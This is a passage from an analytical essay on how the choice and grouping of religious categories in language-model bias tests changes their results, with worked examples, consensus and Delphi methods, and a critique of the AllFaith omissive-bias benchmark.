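| Sorrow | 32% | 10% | 21% | 12% |
| Guilt | 7% | 20% | 14% | 7% |

On average, the model attributed sorrow to Christians nearly twice as often as to Muslims, but the whole difference came from Catholics. It attributed sorrow to Protestants slightly less often than to Muslims. For guilt, the difference came from Protestants. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggest that the sorrow result may reflect the Catholic emphasis on confession and the suffering of Christ, so the model may partly be reproducing doctrine. A tester who used a single Christian category could not have investigated that explanation.

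#### Adding groups from one tradition

Splitting a group can also mislead, because a join-minus-leave score depends on the other groups in the list. Every reply counts once toward joining one religion and once toward leaving another, so the scores for a complete list add up to zero. One religion can therefore score higher only if others score lower.

A model might score every move from a non-Christian group to a Christian one as 5, every move in the opposite direction as 3, and all other moves as 4. One tester uses a single Christian group and four others, such as Hindus and Muslims. Another splits Christians into three groups and keeps the other four.

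| Join-minus-leave score | One Christian group | Three Christian groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each Christian group | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Each other group | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average asymmetry | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The model's replies follow the same rule in both tests, but the longer list of categories makes the model look more asymmetric overall, less favourable to Christians and twice as unfavourable to everyone else.

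The longer list can also change which model looks fairer. A second model that favours Hindus in the same way, and treats Christians like everyone else, has the same average asymmetry as the first model on the short list, 0.8. On the long list, its asymmetry falls to about 0.6, while the first model's rises to 1.1. A developer using the long list would conclude that the second model is much fairer, although the two differ only in which religion they favour.

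This supports the decision to leave out Orthodox Christians and Historically Black Protestants, since adding them would have given more weight to a model's attitude to Christianity. But the test then has no result for either group. A tester could instead include every denomination, give each tradition the same total weight in the averages, and report moves within a tradition separately. In the example, that brings the first model's average asymmetry back to 0.8. The dispute over how to classify Latter-day Saints would remain, because someone would have to decide whether they share the Christian weight or get their own.

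### Which findings survive a different list

People who use these tests can reply that the strongest findings do not depend on the list of categories, which is true of results that don't compare one group with the others. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abubakar Abid and colleagues in which 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups. Splitting Christians into smaller groups or adding Sikhs to the list would not change the 66% figure. Only a change to the Muslim category, such as separating Sunni and Shia Muslims, could affect it.

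Large join-minus-leave scores are also fairly safe. With 14 groups, each religion's score is the average of 13 comparisons. If D is the current score and a tester adds two groups, the new score is

(13D + d₁ + d₂) / 15

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between joining and leaving in the two new comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 7, neither can be lower than −6. A score above 12/13, or about 0.92, therefore cannot become negative. A score of 0.3 becomes negative only if the two new differences average below −1.95. Fairly mild replies could do that, since a 3 for joining and a 5 for leaving give a difference of −2. A score of 0.03 changes sign if they average below about −0.2.

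The findings for Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses were consistent across all 20 models and are probably among the most reliable. The average scores for Buddhists, Muslims, Hindus and Jews were close to zero, so whether models seem to favour or disfavour these groups could depend on which other groups a tester adds.

Israelsen and colleagues write that their patterns persist when the set of religion pairs changes, but the paper's appendices contain no test of this. The closest is a test of different wordings, with three models, two judges and only four groups: atheists, Catholics, Jehovah's Witnesses and Jews. In some versions the user had already decided to convert, had never been very attached to their religion, or had a supportive family. The scores moved somewhat, but each group stayed in its own cluster. This is useful evidence that the wording did not create the differences, but three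 of the four groups were near the top or bottom of the main ranking, where a small shift is least likely to change the order.

The team probably tried at least one other list. Another appendix includes GPT 5.4's reply to a "Protestant" drawn to Orthodox Christianity, and neither "Protestant" nor "Orthodox Christianity" is among the 14 entries. GPT 5.4 scored 5 for that reply and 2 for its reply to a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses. A single reply is not enough to predict how Orthodox Christians would have done in the full test.

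Anyone could test a shorter list of groups without collecting new replies from the models, because the team published its data as part of AllFaith, a benchmark of how models represent religions. They would only have to delete a group and recalculate the scores. Adding both of the omitted Christian groups would take 58 more prompts per model, or 1,160 for all 20 models, which is about a third of the original test.

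### How other tests chose their groups

Most earlier tests included religion as one topic among many. *BBQ* (2021), a set of questions that researchers wrote by hand, covers nine social dimensions relevant to English speakers in the United States. *Ask LLMs Directly, "What shapes your bias?"* (2024) lists ten of its religion labels: Atheist, Buddhist, Catholic, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Mormon, Muslim, Protestant and Sikh.

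Four of those ten labels are for people who call themselves Christian, and one is for Muslims, so a simple average over the labels would give Christians four times the weight of Muslims. Overlapping labels can still be useful, because testers can ask the same questions about "Christian", "Catholic" and "Protestant" and check whether a model treats the first like an average of the other two.

In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) wrote that anyone who selects terms for a bias test "implicitly adopts a taxonomy" that can leave people out. Their dataset, HolisticBias, has nearly 600 terms for describing people. The team brainstormed an initial list, expanded it with synonyms and statistically similar words, and asked more than two dozen people to comment and add terms. They describe consulting experts and communities on race, disability, sexuality and gender identity,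 but no religious community. They also invited the public to keep suggesting changes so that the list would not become fixed.

One of the HolisticBias measures, the share of pairs of terms that a model treats as significantly different, depends on the list in a different way. If a list has two terms and the model treats them differently, the share is 100%. If someone adds a synonym that the model treats exactly like one of them, only two of the three pairs differ and the share falls to 67%. Adding more names for the same community can therefore make a model look less biased.

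Newer tests have not settled on one level of detail. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used two. They gave models a questionnaire with separate scales for attitudes to Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians. They then tested how well models recognise hate speech against six groups, with Christianity as a single group. So if a model seemed hostile to Catholics in the questionnaire, the second test could not show whether it also missed hate speech against them.

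Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, used an even shorter list: Christian, Muslim, Hindu and non-religious. They had three chatbots write financial advice for all 16 pairings of adviser and client from these groups, and collected 432 replies. Only 12% to 18% of the replies were free of what they counted as religious bias, and even non-religious clients often received advice framed by the adviser's faith.

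A short list is reasonable here because the main question was whether chatbots bring religion into financial advice at all. With the 14 groups from the conversion test and the same number of replies per pairing, the study would have needed 5,292 replies instead of 432. But with the short list, the results cannot show whether a Catholic client and an Evangelical client would get the same advice about life insurance.

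## Methods that keep disagreement in view

The best argument for one agreed list is comparability. If a test uses the same groups this year and next, a change in a model's scores reflects the model and not the list. A fixed list also limits the amount of testing, which rises steeply with the number of groups when a test compares every pair. And it stops a developer from trying several groupings and publishing the most flattering one. If a model had a 20% chance of looking fair under each of five groupings, and the results were independent, it would have a 67% chance of looking fair under at least one. Groupings of the same replies give related results, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

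These are strong arguments for fixing a list before testing, but they hold even if the list is wrong or nobody agrees with it. They apply almost as well to two or three lists that a tester publishes in advance. An alternative to consensus is therefore viable if it keeps results comparable, limits costs and fixes the categories before anyone sees the scores.

### Checking for a shared answer first

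A facilitator can apply cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, to the first questionnaire to find out whether the panel already shares a view. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed it for researchers who question people about their culture without knowing the right answers or who knows them. The method estimates both from the pattern of agreement among respondents. Tennis players, for example, should agree with one another about tennis more than non-players do, because players know the same answers and non-players guess.

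The model makes three assumptions:

- One answer key applies to everyone.
- People answer independently, so their answers resemble each other only because they resemble the key.
- Each person is equally likely to know the answer to every question.

That likelihood is the person's competence, D. Someone who does not know the answer guesses evenly among the L options. Two people, i and j, then give the same answer with probability

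DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

For yes-or-no questions, doubling the proportion of answers on which two people match and subtracting 1 removes the effect of guessing and leaves DᵢDⱼ, the product of their competences. Two people with competences of 0.9 and 0.5 should match on 72.5% of questions, which gives a corrected rate of 0.45.

The facilitator puts the corrected rates in a table with one row and one column per panelist. If the model is right, the entry for any two panelists is the product of their competences, apart from chance variation. Factor analysis finds the competences that best fit the table, then extracts further patterns from what remains. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The usual rule is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and every panelist's score on the first pattern should be positive.

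Suppose six panelists answer 40 yes-or-no questions about which belief systems belong together, and each has a competence of 0.8. If they all share one answer key, every corrected rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now suppose the panel has two camps of three, each with its own key. The table below uses 0.64 on the diagonal, where each panelist's row and column meet, and ignores chance.

| Panel | Corrected rate between camps | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
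| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer key | No camps | 3.84 | 0 | No limit |
| Two keys that agree on 20 of 40 questions | 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1 |
| Two keys that agree on 32 of 40 questions | 0.38 | 3.07 | 0.77 | 4 |

The third panel passes the rule, although its two camps give opposite answers to eight questions. When the camps are equal in size, the ratio is the share of questions on which their answer keys agree divided by the share on which they differ, so they can differ on a quarter of the questions and still pass. If the eight include every question about Latter-day Saints, the panel has passed because its camps agree on the easy questions, even though they disagree on the ones that matter.

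Analysing the eight contested questions separately exposes the camps, since one camp has positive scores and the other has negative ones. A facilitator who checked only the ratio would miss a panel split exactly in half, because the second eigenvalue is zero, as it is when the whole panel shares one key.

Unequal camps create another problem. If the third panel had four people in one camp and two in the other, the same calculation would give competences of about 0.77 for the larger camp and 0.63 for the smaller, although all six follow their own camp's key equally well. Competence here means closeness to the group, and the theory weights answers by it, so the minority's answers to a contested question would count for less because fewer people gave them.

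#### What the test found in practice

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71. Estimates of each student's knowledge from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the correct answers, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It missed a question about *Spartacus* because it recovers the beliefs a group shares, including mistaken ones, and most students thought the last name of the film's star was Burton.

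They also reanalysed interviews from a Guatemalan town in which people had sorted 27 diseases. On whether a disease was contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. On whether it needed "hot" or "cold" medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores. When the team analysed the other 12 people separately, they found no shared answer key among them either (24% and 22%), although the split in scores had suggested two camps. A panel can therefore also fail the test because its members have no common view, even within camps. If such a panel later reports 80% agreement on a belief classification, the agreement came from the Delphi rounds, and the facilitator should be able to say which arguments produced it.

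The test assumes independent answers, so a facilitator has to run it before sending any feedback. The 3-to-1 rule is also only a rough guide. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios below 3 for four of eight datasets, yet a consensus model performed well on those too. *What makes partnerships work?*, a study of beliefs about successful partnerships, reports a ratio of 2.96. The researchers concluded that the group shared an overall consensus, but the agreement left over after the first factor suggested that subgroups held their own variations.

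Researchers can look for such subgroups directly. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* applies the test to its whole sample, then to urban and rural people separately. A facilitator could likewise test the whole panel, then each tradition separately. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of the model that allows several answer keys at once.

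Language models may pass the test too easily. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared ten models with people in ten countries on questions from the World Values Survey. On religious values, the models' shared answers matched the human ones completely in five ethnically mixed countries and 80% of the time in five more homogeneous ones. But the first factor explained about 17 percentage points more of the variance among models than among people, so the models got the direction right but understated the disagreement. A high ratio from a simulated panel, such as the medians above 22 in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), is therefore weak evidence that real communities agree.

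The test requires one questionnaire and no model scores, so it keeps the advantages of a fixed list. A single list is reasonable if the experts share an answer key, but if they split into groups with different answers, the facilitator needs another way to report those groups.

### Reporting positions instead of a verdict

Murray Turoff's Policy Delphi keeps the anonymous rounds but does not seek agreement. *The Delphi Technique*, an overview, describes the method's goal as producing the strongest possible opposing views. Linstone and Turoff intended it for questions on which "there are no overall experts, only advocates and referees". They stress that it organises views for a committee and does not make the committee's decision.

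To classify belief systems, panelists could propose options, and the facilitator would word each one as a statement of what testers should do, such as "Latter-day Saints should have their own entry and no higher category". Panelists would rate how desirable and how feasible each option is, and give their reasons. Separate scales help because a panelist may want 40 Christian entries but know that testers can't cover that many. In later rounds, panelists would give the best reply to each argument. The final report would set out each position with its reasons and number of supporters.

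Linstone and Turoff mention one direct comparison, in which a conventional panel and a Delphi study made forecasts about steel at the same time. The forecasts largely agreed, but the panel presented a single definitive view, while the Delphi report showed where its participants were uncertain or disagreed. Anyone who read only the panel's report would have been overconfident in its forecasts.

The facilitator of a Policy Delphi still has to decide which positions to report. Tapio (2003) warned in *Disaggregative policy Delphi* that researchers who write scenarios of the future may follow their own views and oversimplify the material. His version, tried on Finnish transport policy, uses cluster analysis to group similar answers and turns the clusters into scenarios. A facilitator could similarly count the pairs of belief systems that one panelist groups together and another separates, cluster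 panelists with few such differences, and publish one classification for each cluster.

Cluster analysis can return clusters even when the panel has none, so it still requires the facilitator's judgment. The five blocs that divided Christians at different points, from Orthodox to Pentecostal, are an example. Each bloc's classification differs from two of the others on four pairs and from the remaining two on six. The blocs therefore form a ring with no gaps, and software set to find two clusters would divide it arbitrarily. A facilitator should publish the differences within clusters as well as between them, so that readers can see whether the clusters are distinct.

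This method gives testers several lists instead of one. They can still compare models over time if they finalize all the lists before testing and keep using them.

### One test under several classifications

Using several lists need not multiply the work, because testers can collect replies once, for the most detailed list, and regroup the scores afterwards. They have to choose the groupings in advance and report the results under all of them.

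Suppose a model's replies get these average scores on a scale from 1 to 7: Catholics 5.0, Evangelicals 4.0, Latter-day Saints 3.0, Sunni Muslims 3.6, Shia Muslims 3.4 and atheists 4.2. The tester has three classifications. The first keeps all six groups separate. The second and third both merge the two Muslim groups and merge Catholics with Evangelicals, but only the third also counts Latter-day Saints as Christians.

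| Finding | Latter-day Saints counted as Christian | Latter-day Saints separate from Christians | All six groups separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muslims score below atheists | Yes (3.5 and 4.2) | Yes (3.5 and 4.2) | Yes, both branches |
| Christians score above Muslims | Yes (4.0 and 3.5) | Yes (4.5 and 3.5) | Catholics and Evangelicals only |
| Christians score above atheists | No (4.0 and 4.2) | Yes (4.5 and 4.2) | Catholics only |

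Only the first finding holds under all three classifications. The third depends on whether Latter-day Saints count as Christians, so a tester who reported it using only one classification would take a side in that dispute without saying so.

A finding that fails this check can still matter. In the example, Latter-day Saints have the lowest score, but this is visible only when they have their own entry. Publishing only findings that hold under every classification would hide the clearest sign of a problem. Testers should use the check to qualify claims about broad groups, and publish the detailed scores whether or not a finding passes.

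The check is also only as reliable as the classifications it uses. A developer could choose three nearly identical ones, so that almost every result holds, and a critic could add an absurd one that overturns a sound result. Basing the classifications on positions from a Policy Delphi would make both harder, because each would have panelists who support it. Testers also need separate prompts for broad names such as "Christian", and writing these is the main extra work.

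### Letting people name themselves

Testers could also ask people what they call themselves and put those words in the prompts. This respects the people described, but their answers do not form a consistent set of categories. For *Good Faith Design* (2025), Lutz, Olsen and colleagues interviewed 48 people from 11 faiths about technology. Their table of participants describes eight people only as "Christian" and others as "Lutheran", "Greek Orthodox" or "Evangelical". One is "Mormon", and two are "Christian (Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints)". Elsewhere, the paper lists Mormonism and Christianity as separate religions.

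If testers used these descriptions as entries, a Lutheran would fit two of them, and Latter-day Saints would count as two communities. Some labels also need context. The table describes one rabbi only as "Conservative" and another as "Liberal", but a prompt about "a Conservative" would probably measure a model's attitude to political conservatives.

Self-identification also misses the harm caused by how others classify a person. A model that misclassifies a Sikh as a Muslim may give him a reply based on stereotypes about Muslims, whatever he calls himself. Some people hide their beliefs because stating them is dangerous, so a list built from volunteers' answers will leave them out.

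An open list can grow without limit, and its names can change from year to year, so it loses the advantages of a fixed list. Testers can recover most of those advantages by freezing the names for each edition of a test and publishing which groups each name belongs to under each classification. Communities would then choose the names, and readers could see and dispute the groupings.

### A benchmark that hardly needs a list

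The AllFaith benchmark of May 2026 avoids most of these decisions by measuring whether models mention religion at all. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, gave 27 models 150 questions about everyday life that don't mention religion, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" An answer gets full credit for any reference to a religious idea, practice or leader. The team calls a systematic failure to raise a relevant perspective "omissive bias" and does not interpret its results as hostility to religion.

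Most of the questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from 837,989 conversations. Two language models then narrowed these to about 1,100 whose answers would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. The researchers chose 205 of these and added 138 from religious and academic contributors, for a pool of 343.

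For a baseline, the team surveyed 1,125 US adults. Each read ten questions that might come up "between two ordinary people" and rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Each question received about 33 ratings, and most averages were near 3 ("maybe"). The final benchmark contains the 150 questions on which the models' answers differed most from these expectations.

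Each model answered each question once, with no system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, itself one of the 27 models, judged the answers. On average, only 8.4% of answers mentioned religion. Most models were close to 10%, while Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often. Across all 343 questions, people's expectations correlated only weakly with the models' behaviour (0.257).

#### What the simple score gains and loses

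The benchmark has the advantages of a single list without needing a panel to agree on one. It uses 150 prompts per model, anyone can repeat it next year, and it has no groupings that researchers could choose after seeing the scores. Nobody has to decide whether Latter-day Saints are Christians, because a reference to a bishop counts regardless of the bishop's church.

The score doesn't measure how a model treats different religions. A model would score 100% whether it recommended a Christian pastor to everyone or suggested a rabbi, an imam or a monk as the situation required. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that a shallow or inappropriate mention also earns credit. The benchmark therefore can't replace a fairness test. Researchers could use the same answers to record which traditions a model mentions, but they would need a list of traditions to do so.

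Even this benchmark has to draw a line between religious and secular, and it does so inconsistently. The paper names meditation as a religious practice that earns credit, but its introduction contrasts meditation with prayer, and the judge's instructions do not mention meditation. Whether Buddhist practice counts may therefore depend on the judge. In one published example, GPT-5.4 suggested that a user who regretted past mistakes consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", and the paper presents this answer as having no religious content.

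#### The effect of keeping the largest mismatches

The team chose the benchmark's questions partly because models failed to mention religion when answering them, so the 8.4% figure does not estimate how often models mention religion in general. Suppose models always mentioned religion on 137 of the 343 questions and never on the other 206, and people's expectations of a mention were equally high for all 343. The overall rate would be 40%, but the 150 questions with the largest mismatches would all come from the 206 without a mention, so the rate on the benchmark would be 0%.

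The selection probably exaggerates people's expectations too. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, an average of 33 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.23. Choosing large mismatches favours questions whose raters happened to give high scores, and these questions would probably score slightly lower in a new survey. Models can still be compared on the same 150 questions. This selection does not affect the correlation of 0.257, but the earlier filtering left few questions on which people expected no religion, and that alone can weaken a correlation.

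The selection also changed whose questions remained:

| Source | Questions in the pool | Questions in the benchmark | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat | 205 | 109 | 53% |
| Latter-day Saint | 60 | 26 | 43% |
| Protestant | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Jewish | 28 | 5 | 18% |
| Catholic | 26 | 3 | 12% |

Of the 41 contributed questions in the final set, 26 come from Latter-day Saint materials and none from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisations. Wingate and colleagues plan to include more communities. For now, the contributed questions overrepresent one community and leave out others, as an unbalanced Delphi panel would.

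The paper's claim about where models leave religion out is also uncertain. According to the abstract and discussion, models mention religion more readily on abstract questions about death and truth than on practical ones about grief or marriage. But in the results section, grief and happiness are among the higher-scoring themes, and meaning and personal ethics are among the lower ones. The two accounts may group the questions differently, which would be another case of categories changing a result.

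The baseline depends on who answered the survey. Catholics were the largest group (21.9%), followed by people who were "nothing in particular" (18.3%). A survey in Indonesia or Sweden could give quite different expectations. Respondents who were more religious generally expected more references to religion, but the benchmark uses only the average for each question. An average of 3 can come from 32 people who all answered "maybe", or from 16 who answered "definitely yes" and 16 who answered "definitely not". A model that never mentions religion would get the same score in both cases, although in the second it would do exactly what half of them expected.
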